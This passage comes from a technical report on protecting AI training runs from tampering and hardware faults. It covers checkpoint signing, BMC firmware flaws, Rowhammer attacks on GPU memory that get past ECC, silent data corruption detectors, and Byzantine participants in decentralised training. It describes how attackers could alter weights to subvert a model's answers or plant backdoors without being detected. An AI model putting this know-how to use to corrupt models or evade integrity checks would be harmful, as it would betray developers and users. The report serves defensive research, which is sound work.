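| Time on one core | 14,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per second | 14,000 seconds, or nearly four hours |
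| Time on 1,000 cores | 14,000 seconds ÷ 1,000 | 14 seconds |

The work is easy to divide because the checkpoint already consists of shards. Each core hashes 14 gigabytes. SHA-256, a common type of hash, is 32 bytes long, so a list of 1,000 hashes takes up 32 kilobytes, and signing it takes almost no time. If a run saved a checkpoint every half hour and stopped training for the 14 seconds needed to hash it, the running time would increase by less than 1 per cent. Training doesn't have to stop, because processor cores can hash a saved copy while the GPUs continue training.

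The calculation leaves out the time to read the data. Reading 14 terabytes back from remote storage could take much longer than hashing it, so it is better to hash each shard while it is still in the memory of the machine that produced it. This is also safer, because a hash computed after the file reaches storage would match the file even if someone had altered it on the way. The software has to hash the data again when it loads a checkpoint, which adds a similar delay to each restart.

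Researchers have also moved hashing to GPUs. *Sentry* (2025) describes software that can check a whole model or a single layer on the GPU by combining the hashes of small pieces into one. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a version for Intel's GPUs that creates a hash when a training program saves a checkpoint and checks the model when the program loads it. However, current CPUs are fast enough to make hashing practical if developers spread the work across the cluster.

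### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Suppose a forged message alters a gradient at step 10,000. All the chips apply the update, and the run saves a checkpoint at step 10,200. The signing program hashes the weights it receives and signs the hash. When a restart loads this checkpoint, the signature is valid, even though the weights include the effects of the altered gradient.

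| Event | Does the signature check fail? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a gradient before the run saves the checkpoint | No |
| Someone changes a shard in storage after signing | Yes |
| Someone replaces the whole model after signing | Yes, unless they can also use the signing key |
| An insider with permission to sign approves an altered file | No, though a public log would record the signing |
| A restart loads an older signed checkpoint by mistake | No, unless the software also checks which one it should load |

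A provenance record lists the data, code and settings that went into a model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that runs an engineer's training job, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record of them. Someone else can later check whether the model and dataset match the record. The platform creates the record during training, so the engineer cannot simply write a convenient account afterwards.

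The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends adopting these measures in stages. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), a company would first sign its models, then link the signatures to show which model or dataset came from which. Finally, it would add signed statements about things like test results and set rules for which models it accepts.

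Linked records would also help after an attack. If a team found an altered checkpoint, it could trace all the later checkpoints and models that depended on it. But a provenance record is only as reliable as the system that makes it. The record could list the correct dataset and program even if a chip had produced a wrong result or someone had altered a message on the network. To check whether training led from one signed checkpoint to the next, the team would need other evidence, such as the results of repeating part of the run.

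### Signing during training

Public descriptions of model signing mostly concern finished models. According to OpenSSF, Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, creates a signature when a user uploads a model and verifies the signature on its own servers. AI/ML WG (2026), a progress report by the OpenSSF group that Maruseac leads, lists IBM and Cohere as companies that have adopted signing. It also describes new projects on GPU hashing and end-to-end provenance. None of these accounts names a frontier developer that signs its intermediate checkpoints.

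That is weak evidence about what the companies do. A developer has little reason to publish details of its internal storage, and it could sign checkpoints for its own use without telling anyone. Maruseac now works on security at OpenAI, but in the podcast he spoke for the OpenSSF project and did not describe OpenAI's practice. In July 2026 he said signing everything a training pipeline produces was part of an "ideal future", perhaps a few years away.

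The Sigstore developers have proposed that training frameworks sign model files automatically when an engineer saves them with the normal command. An attacker who controlled the training job could still have it sign altered weights, so the signing program should run separately from the job and record which job made each request. An attacker who could only change files in storage would be unable to produce a valid signature, and the training job would reject the altered checkpoint at the next restart.

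## Firmware and GPU memory below the operating system

A signature protects a model file until software loads it. The weights then stay in memory while the model runs, and several parts of a server can change that memory without going through the operating system. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, changed a model's answers this way. Researchers at the University of Toronto have corrupted GPU memory a different way, using only an ordinary program running on the same card. These experiments used models that had already been trained, and no one appears to have publicly demonstrated either kind of attack on a training run.

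### The layers beneath a training program

A training program uses the GPU through a driver, a part of the operating system with full control of the card. The driver gives each program its share of GPU memory and keeps it out of other programs' memory. Firmware, which is software that a device stores and runs itself, operates below the driver. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small processor inside NVIDIA GPUs that runs firmware to start the card and manage its resources. Memory controllers, which are circuits in the GPU and the main processor, carry each request to the memory chips.

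Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own firmware, operating system and network address, according to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026). Administrators use it to remotely check temperatures, install firmware or recover a crashed server, and some of these functions work even when the server is switched off. Some servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), such as the BlueField-3, which is a network card with its own processors.

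| Component | Normal job | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Divides GPU memory among programs | Can read or change anything in GPU memory |
| GPU firmware | Starts and manages the card | Works beneath the driver, on the GPU itself |
| DPU | Handles network traffic | Can reach the server's main memory if protections are off |
| BMC | Administers the server | Can change how the server starts and what firmware it runs |

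Security software usually runs on the main processor and watches the programs, files and connections that the operating system handles. A BMC runs a separate operating system, so its activity is outside what this software watches. A device with direct access to memory can change data without the main processor carrying out any instructions, as RDMA does between machines. A hardware component called the IOMMU can limit which parts of main memory each device may use, but only if the owner has turned it on and set it up correctly.

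Eclypsium's report on the demonstration, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), uses the term "integrity gap" for the difference between the model that someone checked and the one that is running. For example, a compromised device could change some of a model's weights in memory after a server has verified the model's hash and loaded it. Hashing the file again would not detect the change, because the copy on disk is still intact. Software that hashes weights in GPU memory, like the Sentry system, can narrow this gap for a finished model, but its result is only as trustworthy as the machine that computes it.

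### What Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated

NVIDIA and Eclypsium set out to show how a compromised server could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). The researchers altered a model's weights remotely. In one test, this raised the model's estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate medical help. 何 (2026) writes in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that an attacker could make such a change in less than a minute and users would not notice.

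These results are closer to subversion than to sabotage, because the model kept working and gave answers that could suit an attacker. Their precision is harder to judge, because press accounts by 何 and by Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, do not name the model and identify the hardware only as an NVIDIA computing platform. Neither reports the Taiwan probabilities before and after the change, or whether answers on other subjects stayed the same. An attacker who could shift one answer without affecting the rest would be much harder to catch than one who made the model worse in general.

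Kalaycı reports that the attacker already had to control the server's DPU or BMC, and that certain protections had to be off. An NVIDIA spokesperson said the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Eclypsium replied that these protections depend on how well owners configure and use them. Both statements can be true, so a cluster's owner still has to check the settings on every server, including any that a technician changed during a repair and did not restore.

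Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes a further warning from Eclypsium's report that a small change in memory might make a coding model recommend an unsafe software package or weaken a security check in the code it writes. This would be more useful to a spy than a bad medical answer, but the report presents it only as a possibility. Geller also notes that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and drivers. Someone who already has full control there does not need a BMC to change weights. Attacking the lower layers adds concealment and, with firmware, a way to stay after the owner reinstalls the operating system.

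Eclypsium sells a product that checks hardware and firmware in AI data centres, so it gains when customers worry about this problem. It also has a business tie to NVIDIA, whose start-up programme it joined in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). However, two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and judged them credible. In its reply, NVIDIA disputed how exposed a well-protected server would be but did not deny that the demonstration worked.

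### Eighteen flaws in management controllers

NVIDIA's security researchers have shown that gaining control of a BMC can be easy. They found 18 vulnerabilities in firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) supplies for many data-centre servers and wrote nine working exploits, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. The flaws ranged from poor password handling to memory errors. Some could be exploited only after logging in, but at least one let an attacker run code before logging in. The firmware also lacked several defences that have long been standard in ordinary operating systems.

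The team reached the server's main operating system from the controller without any user's password. It also confirmed that the controller could switch off Secure Boot, which lets a server start only software with an approved signature. An attacker who did this could change the system before any security software started. NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which issued fixes. NVIDIA also published its own CVEs so that affected customers could act sooner.

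A separate flaw in AMI's firmware, CVE-2024-54085, has the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes it as a way to bypass the controller's login over the network.

| Finding | Affected part | Access needed | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 18 vulnerabilities | AMI firmware for BMCs | A connection to the controller, plus a login for some flaws | Control of the BMC and, from there, of the server | AMI's fixes; a separate network for management |
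| CVE-2024-54085 | AMI's MegaRAC firmware for BMCs | A connection to the controller; no valid login | Entry to the controller without authentication | Corrected firmware from the server's supplier |

Malicious code in a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can survive a reinstallation of the operating system. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that such an implant could remain in a rented server after one customer left and the next arrived. Developers who rent whole servers for training therefore cannot infer from an empty disk that the firmware is clean. They need the provider to reinstall or verify the firmware between customers, or hardware that can attest to what it is running.

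NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server built for AI work, has a BMC too. Eclypsium has claimed that a backdoor in a DGX controller could give an attacker control of all the software on the machine, including models and training data. NVIDIA's results make that plausible, though Eclypsium was describing a possible attack, not an actual incident. NVIDIA advises owners to keep BMCs on an isolated network, never connect them to the internet, install updates quickly and record changes to firmware and settings. That record would be especially valuable after a suspicious training run, because the operating system's logs might contain no trace of the intruder.

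### How Rowhammer changes memory

Rowhammer exploits the physics of memory chips, so it doesn't depend on a firmware mistake or a stolen password. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row at a set interval, which is 32 milliseconds for GDDR6, the memory in many graphics cards (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *GPUThor*). Using one row slightly disturbs its neighbours. If a program uses a row often enough between refreshes, a cell in the next row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program can change data this way without having permission to access it.

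Researchers discovered this in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. Chip makers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but later attacks evaded these circuits.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position in the number. In a common 16-bit format, one bit holds the sign, five set the scale and ten hold the digits. The table shows how a flipped bit changes a weight of 0.25.

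| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Last of the ten digit bits | 0.2502 |
| Sign bit | −0.25 |
| First of the five scale bits | 16,384 |

A small change to one of a model's weights would hardly affect its output, while a large one could swamp every calculation that uses the weight. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on GPU memory. The target was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The attacker ran an ordinary program on the card, which alternated between the attacker's work and the victim's. A single flipped bit cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is what random guessing among 1,000 categories would achieve.

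Any routine test of the model would reveal this sabotage. More troubling, the attacker needed no special rights. NVIDIA responded by advising customers to turn on error correction, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

### Error correction and its limits

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits alongside the data that let the memory controller detect changes. On these workstation cards, each 16 bytes of data appear to have one extra byte. That is enough to repair any single flipped bit and to detect, but not repair, any two. If three or more bits flip in the same 16 bytes, the controller may try to repair the data, produce another wrong value, and report no uncorrectable error.

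ECC takes up about 6 per cent of the A6000's memory and can slow work by up to 10 per cent. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, so the setup they attacked in GPUBreach was realistic.

GPUBreach made Rowhammer far more powerful by corrupting the page tables, which record where each program's data lies in GPU memory and keep programs apart. On an A6000, this gave the attacker access to everything in the card's memory, and the attacker could copy the weights of a language model. The researchers also changed one instruction in the copy of an NVIDIA mathematics library held in memory, which reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to zero without changing any weights. A hash of the weights would therefore still have matched, and reloading the model from a clean file might not have helped.

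The attacker could also go from the GPU to controlling the whole server, even with the IOMMU on. Two other teams took over a server in a similar way, but their attacks needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. NVIDIA responded to GPUBreach by saying it might update its Rowhammer notice.

Until GPUThor in August 2026, ECC stopped every known Rowhammer attack on GPUs, because the attacks flipped few bits and rarely two close together. On four workstation cards with ECC off, GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the original GPUHammer work. Samples of the cards' memory contained 387 places with two flips in the same 16 bytes and two places with three.

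With ECC on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped all work on the GPU until someone reset it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. After enough such errors, the card reports itself as defective. The researchers also took control of the host while ECC was on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* attributes that result to all four cards, but Lin and colleagues tested it only on the A6000. The company that rented them the other three cards offered no way to turn ECC on.

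| Attack | Cards tested, all with GDDR6 | ECC | Access needed | Main effect | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | Off | Ordinary program on a shared GPU | Accuracy falls from 80% to 0.1% | Turn on ECC |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | Off | Ordinary program on the GPU | Access to all GPU memory, then control of the server | Turn on ECC |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Off on all four, and on for the A6000 | Ordinary program on the GPU | Crashes and control of the server despite ECC | ECC as a partial defence; keep untrusted programs off the card |

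NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August that advises users to keep ECC on, isolate devices with the IOMMU, monitor memory errors and restrict untrusted work, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*. ECC is still worth its overhead because it repairs most of the bit flips and turns many of the rest into crashes, which waste time but do not put wrong values into the model.

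### From a model in use to a training run

The weaknesses in BMCs apply directly to training servers, which have the same controllers. An intruder who gains control of the host could stop a job or change its code and files. The experiments that altered weights in memory are harder to apply to training, because they used fixed weights and a training run updates its weights at every step.

In a common arrangement, the software replaces the 16-bit weights after each step with new ones made from the optimiser's more precise 32-bit copy. If a bit flips in the 16-bit copy, the wrong value lasts only until the next replacement, but the chip may send other chips a wrong gradient before then. A weight's jump from 0.25 to 16,384 would probably show up in the loss or the gradient norm.

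An error in the 32-bit copy lasts longer, since each update starts from the value already there. When several chips hold the same weights, a checksum can reveal that one copy differs. Many systems save memory by splitting the 32-bit copy among the chips. A chip with an error in its part then sends the wrong value to the others, so their copies agree and comparing checksums does not reveal the error.

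Program code, unlike the weights, normally stays the same between training steps. The mathematics library that the GPUBreach team altered is used in training as well as in answering questions, so a similar change could affect step after step. Because the code should not change, a defender can compare the copy in memory with a trusted one, which is impossible for the weights. The GPUBreach experiment tested only finished models. A change crude enough to reduce their accuracy to zero would probably make training fail visibly, as the runs at ByteDance did.

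Eclypsium's result is the hardest to apply to training. Its changes only had to affect the next answers, but a change made during training would also have to survive later updates. Without an experiment, it is unclear how often a targeted change would last.

The published Rowhammer attacks were on GDDR6 memory, but the H100 and B200, the chips that matter most for large models, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips beside the processor. GPUBreach reports that no one had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3. It also notes that NVIDIA's security notice lists the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and B200, among those that may be affected. The lack of a demonstration is only modest reassurance, because attacks defeated ECC little more than a year after it was recommended as a remedy.

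For now, the better protection is that Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the target GPU. As with shared network cards, strangers are a smaller concern for a large training run than a colleague's job or malicious code in the training software. Either of those may already have easier ways to do harm.

Developers can also watch the GPU's count of corrected memory errors, since a Rowhammer attempt on a card with ECC is likely to cause many of them. A sudden rise on one card is a good reason to take that card out of the run and check what it was running. The count alone can't confirm an attack, because a memory chip that is wearing out can produce the same rise.

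## Faulty chips as evidence of what corrupted training looks like

Even without an attacker, faulty chips sometimes produce wrong results and raise no error. This is called silent data corruption, and it happens about once every week or two in the largest training runs. These accidents are the best public evidence of how a run behaves when some of its numbers are wrong, because researchers have studied them on real machines. Severe corruption often makes the loss jump, but most of the cases ByteDance recently recorded in its own training runs had no visible effect.

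### How a chip fails silently

Manufacturing defects, wear and occasionally cosmic rays can make a chip miscalculate. Error-correcting codes protect stored data, but the circuits that do arithmetic have few such checks, so a program uses a wrong sum or product as if it were right. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper from Meta, describes a processor that gave wrong answers only for certain inputs and showed nothing unusual in its logs or health readings. To isolate the fault, engineers had to cut a test program from 430,000 lines to 60.

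GPUs fail in the same way. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Some produced errors only in particular operations, number formats or ranges of values. When the researchers repeated the work that had first raised suspicion, the worst GPUs failed every time and the least affected failed about once in 100 million attempts. Their temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same as those of healthy GPUs.

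Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs that ByteDance encountered. Testing chips when they are new is not enough either, because only a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs entered service, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year.

### How often it happens

The expected number of incidents is the rate per chip-hour multiplied by the number of chips and the length of the run in hours. The best recent rate comes from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* by Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They monitored 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's training jobs and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or about one per 1.9 million GPU-hours.

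| GPUs in the run | Average time between incidents at that rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 222 years |
| 1,000 | 81 days |
| 10,000 | 8 days |
| 100,000 | 19 hours |

The result for 10,000 GPUs is close to an older estimate from Google. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, said the team could expect silent corruption to affect training every week or two. The rate was similar in Meta's training of Llama 3. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption, or one every nine days.

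Google reported a figure from a newer run in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). During that model's training, software repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps because their results looked suspicious, and 6 per cent of those repeats revealed genuine hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. Meta counted only corruption that stopped the run, while Google counted only corruption in steps that already looked suspicious, so the companies' figures show the rough scale of the problem rather than a trend.

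*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres cause silent corruption, a rate that has not materially improved over four generations of chips. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 chips would contain about 16 faulty ones. Training puts an unusually heavy load on chips, which can expose defects that factory tests miss.

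Removing bad chips helps. ByteDance's system found 13 incidents in the first half of the monitoring period and five in the second, as engineers took faulty GPUs out of service. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a loss that was no longer a valid number. Without the monitoring, the other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Faulty servers compared with healthy ones

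Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. Some had worked at first and begun to fail after being used for training. The researchers paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, with the same data and settings. They also fixed the order of every calculation so that two healthy servers would produce identical results, down to the last bit, and any difference would come from the faulty hardware.

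The researchers compared the faulty server with the healthy one at three levels. To study single computations, they replaced the faulty server's result with the healthy one's after each part of a layer, which stopped errors from building up. To study single optimiser steps, they copied the healthy server's weights to the faulty server after every update. Finally, they let both models train without any correction.

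| Level | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One computation | Outputs of the parts of each layer | Up to 2.9% of values wrong on the worst server and none on three others; some values wrong by a factor of more than 100 |
| One optimiser step | Gradients | A difference of at most 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm |
| A training period | Loss and weights | Almost identical loss, but weights that moved steadily apart |

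The errors came in bursts. The weights of a model trained on one faulty server matched those of the healthy model for 450 steps, then quickly diverged. Models trained on servers with very different error rates drifted at similar speeds. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the path then determines how fast the two models separate.

Faulty chips can change the course of training without making the model worse. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a published language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, the model trained on a healthy server answered 90.8 per cent correctly. Training on a healthy server with the data in a different order changed 6.7 per cent of the answers, and training on nearly all the faulty servers changed no more than that.

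One faulty server produced a model that scored zero. Its loss had jumped near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. Models trained on other servers had similar jumps in the middle of training and recovered. The timing of a fault could therefore determine whether it ruined the model.

These experiments used one server at a time, so every calculation for a model ran on faulty hardware. In a large run, one bad server contributes only a small part of each gradient, so its effect would usually be weaker. But the experiments that trained models from scratch were short and produced no jumps in loss, which do occur in long runs.

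### Checking the arithmetic

If the loss can look normal while the weights change, developers need another way to detect corruption. The simplest is to check for infinities and invalid numbers, but this catches little. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, found that only about 1 per cent of corrupted values were of either kind.

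A checksum can test a matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of training. Suppose a chip multiplies the row (1, 2) by a table whose rows are (3, 4) and (5, 6). The result is (13, 16), which adds up to 29. The chip can get the same total with less arithmetic by adding up each row of the table, which gives 7 and 11, and then calculating 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 = 29. If a fault turns the 16 into 20, the result adds up to 33 and the two totals no longer match.

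Ma and colleagues tried this on their faulty servers and found it unreliable. One difficulty is that training uses 16-bit numbers, and rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. A GPU adds up the products in 32-bit precision before rounding the result to 16 bits, so AEGIS, a system built by Lei and colleagues, takes the checksum before the rounding. In their tests, checksums taken after rounding worked equally well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

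AEGIS also checks calculations that many training runs already repeat. To save memory, these runs discard intermediate results after the forward pass and calculate them again for the backward pass. AEGIS computes a short fingerprint of the results each time, and the two fingerprints should match exactly. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents. It also caught a single flipped bit in a GPU's high-bandwidth memory that error correction had not reported. That flip was accidental, but attackers can use Rowhammer to flip bits deliberately.

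In production, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86 per cent on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. To limit the slowdown, it checks only a sample of the matrix multiplications and leaves some minor operations unprotected. Other tests found one more faulty GPU, which AEGIS missed because the errors were outside the parts it covers. Lei and colleagues say they cannot rule out further misses. But when they tested AEGIS on eight machines already known to be faulty, it identified all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests identified two.

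### Watching the size of each update

Altenbernd and colleagues try to catch only the errors that do real damage. They simulated faults with software that flipped a chosen bit in a number just before a GPU multiplied it, then restored the number. The error therefore entered one calculation but left no wrong value in the register that held the number.

Most flips had little effect on the loss. Only those in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, measurably changed it. Faults in the backward pass did far more damage than faults in the forward pass. However, the weights moved away from those of the fault-free run in every case the researchers compared. The loss also depended on how often the fault occurred. After 1,000 steps, it was 7.38 with a fault at every step, 4.77 with one in every ten steps, and 4.30 with one in every thousand, the same as without faults.

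The experiments also exposed a weakness in gradient clipping. If the gradient norm becomes infinite, clipping divides by infinity and sets every gradient to zero. The optimiser then updates the weights using only its running averages of past gradients. In a large run, one faulty chip could waste the work that thousands of others did in that step.

The researchers' detector measures the typical size of the weight changes within each group of weights and records the largest as *R*. It raises an alarm when *R* changes by more than this amount from one step to the next:

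μ / (α × √Δ*G*)

Here μ is the average change in *R* during the early part of training, Δ*G* is the increase in the gradient norm since the last step, and α is a sensitivity setting, which the researchers set to 0.05. The limit is 20 times the average change if the norm rises by 1, and twice the average change if it rises by 100. An infinite or invalid norm always raises an alarm. After an alarm, the software repeats the step, which should give the correct result if the fault has passed.

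To test the method, the researchers trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps. A fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted up to five steps.

| Weights | Final loss without faults | With faults | With faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The detector removed that setback and slowed training by about 1 per cent. The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers chose faults with strong effects and switched them off while a step was being repeated. A real defect could return during the repeat, and frequent faults would require replacing the chip. The detector also does not flag errors that barely change the size of an update, and the researchers tested it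 only on single GPUs.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

A fault that disturbs the loss only slightly can still do considerable damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the immediate effect of faults with the effect that remained at the end of training. The study used two small models, with 135 million and 124 million weights. In 1 per cent of steps, it flipped random bits in 100,000 numbers at one point in the model. It compared the resulting loss with that of fault-free runs, allowing for the slight normal differences between such runs.

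The results depended on where in the model a forward-pass fault occurred. Language models use attention, which lets each token draw information from others. The model calculates a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares queries with keys to determine how much information each token draws from the others, and the values contain that information.

Faults in the attention values, and in most other parts of the forward pass, caused large jumps in loss that faded as training continued. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. The model converts its comparisons of queries and keys into attention weights that add up to one, so even a very large error cannot push a weight above one. The error therefore barely shows in the loss at first, but the model still learns from attention to the wrong tokens. Faults in the backward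 pass did similar damage almost everywhere they occurred.

Xia and colleagues used these findings to build a protection called TrainSDC. It calculates the queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much selected layers change the size of the numbers passing through them, and checks whether any chip's measurements differ from the others'. If either check finds a discrepancy, the software repeats the step.

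The third part protects the backward pass by multiplying the loss by 32,768 before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number before updating the weights. The update stays the same, but the chip handles larger numbers in between. A flipped exponent bit often makes a very small number enormous, but it is more likely to shrink these larger numbers, which does less harm.

The protection slowed training by 1.65 per cent on a model with the Llama 3.2-1B design and by 6.76 per cent on one with the Qwen3-0.6B design. The researchers also tested other methods under the same faults. The table gives the results for the Llama design, with the final loss measured against a fault-free run.

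| Protection | Slowdown | Extra loss, 10 wrong numbers per fault | Extra loss, 100,000 wrong numbers per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.0172 | Training failed |
| Alarm for jumps in loss | Almost none | 0.0172 | 0.115 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 12.1% | 0.0108 | 0.0054 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | Less than 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

The alarm for jumps in loss did not help against the smaller faults. Altenbernd and colleagues' detector helped against both smaller and larger faults, but it added far more overhead than the 1 per cent they had measured, so its overhead evidently depends on the set-up. Xia and colleagues designed both the test and the method that did best in it, and an independent comparison might find a smaller advantage.

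TrainSDC's alarms also missed many errors. In the forward pass, they caught 43 per cent of the smaller faults and 86 per cent of the larger ones on the Llama design, compared with 41 and 78 per cent on the Qwen design. The final loss still stayed close to normal, so the missed faults did little lasting harm to the models' ability to predict text. There was one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

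### Are altered weights easy to notice?

Banerjee and Aarne think direct changes to the weights are easy to notice, and they give two crude methods as examples. Setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise makes the loss rise sharply. Developers would notice a sudden rise because they record each checkpoint's validation loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training.

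The fault studies support this argument when the damage is severe. Unprotected training failed completely under the larger faults in Xia and colleagues' study, and the model that scored zero in Ma and colleagues' study had shown a clear jump in loss. Lei and colleagues describe a real incident on a job with around 10,000 GPUs in which both the loss and the gradient norm rose sharply. A developer watching either measure would have known that something was wrong.

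The same studies show that weights can change without a visible change in the loss. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the models' weights moved steadily apart while their losses remained almost identical. Altenbernd and colleagues found altered weights in every faulty run they compared, although the loss usually stayed near normal. Zheng and colleagues recorded values during a run on faulty GPUs and found errors well before the loss changed. By the time the loss jumps, several saved checkpoints may already be affected.

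Comparing the loss with earlier checkpoints is also hard. Ma and colleagues could measure small differences because they compared each faulty server with a healthy one doing identical work. A developer training a large model normally has no such comparison and must judge whether the loss looks plausible. Even a large jump has several possible causes. ByteDance's engineers once restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint on a cluster with a defective GPU. The loss jumped in some runs, at different steps, while other runs went normally. Zheng and colleagues say engineers in this position often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug.

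These results do not fully refute Banerjee and Aarne, who were writing about someone changing the weights directly. Most of the faults in these studies instead corrupted calculations, and the errors reached the weights through the optimiser. Much of the resulting drift was also harmless, so there was little damage to detect in the loss. Their argument holds for changes that make a model much worse at predicting text. For smaller changes to a saved checkpoint, a hash is a far better test than the loss.

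### What accidents cannot show about tampering

The detection rates in these studies are for accidental errors. They give little indication of how often the same detectors would catch a person, who can choose errors that escape notice. For example, Lei and colleagues saw no corruption from communication between chips, probably because network equipment checks for transmission errors. A deliberate forgery can pass such checks.

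The studies also measured damage to a model's quality, while an attacker who subverts a model aims to produce particular behaviour. Ma, Altenbernd, Xia and their colleagues recorded losses, accuracy, matching answers and distances between weights. None of them looked for a backdoor, and a random fault would be very unlikely to create one, so the studies are more informative about sabotage than about subversion.

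Because chips also corrupt training by accident, tampering can be mistaken for a hardware fault. When silent corruption occurs every week or two, a developer who finds one wrong gradient has good reason to suspect a chip. Checking where the error recurs can help distinguish a faulty chip from tampering. Lei and colleagues could reproduce the fault on the GPU responsible for every hardware incident that AEGIS confirmed. The system also raised an alarm because of a bug in the training software that wrote data to the wrong part of memory. When an error does not follow any particular chip, the software and the records of who changed it are the next things to check.

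## Training among participants who do not trust one another

Decentralised training uses machines with different owners to train a single model. No one controls all the machines, so researchers assume that some participants will send wrong numbers on purpose. They have built defences that stopped most serious sabotage in tests with small models but have been less successful against backdoors. A developer that owns its whole cluster could use some of these methods, but most of these defences fail if the same malicious software is running on most of the machines.

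### Why researchers expect malicious participants

A university group may have only a few GPUs, but several such groups can train a bigger model by pooling their machines over the internet. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) compares this with Folding@home, where volunteers donate computing time to protein research. In federated learning, a related method, each participant trains on data that it keeps private, such as hospital records, and shares only the resulting changes to the model.

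One participant with a broken machine or bad intentions can ruin everyone else's work, and an open project cannot vet everyone who joins. Paying participants for gradients adds a motive to cheat, because making gradients up costs less than computing them. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) argues that decentralised training has to withstand malicious participants, especially when such incentives exist.

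Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, including random or carefully chosen numbers, or send nothing. The term covers faulty machines as well as malicious people. Gorbunov and colleagues also assume that Byzantine participants can work together and know almost everything about the run except the honest participants' secret keys.

### Averages, medians and unusual data

All-reduce normally averages the gradients, so one participant can shift the result by any amount. One alternative is the coordinate-wise median, which sorts the participants' values for each weight and takes the middle one. The table compares the two methods for one weight and five participants.

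| Situation | Numbers sent | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest, similar data | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
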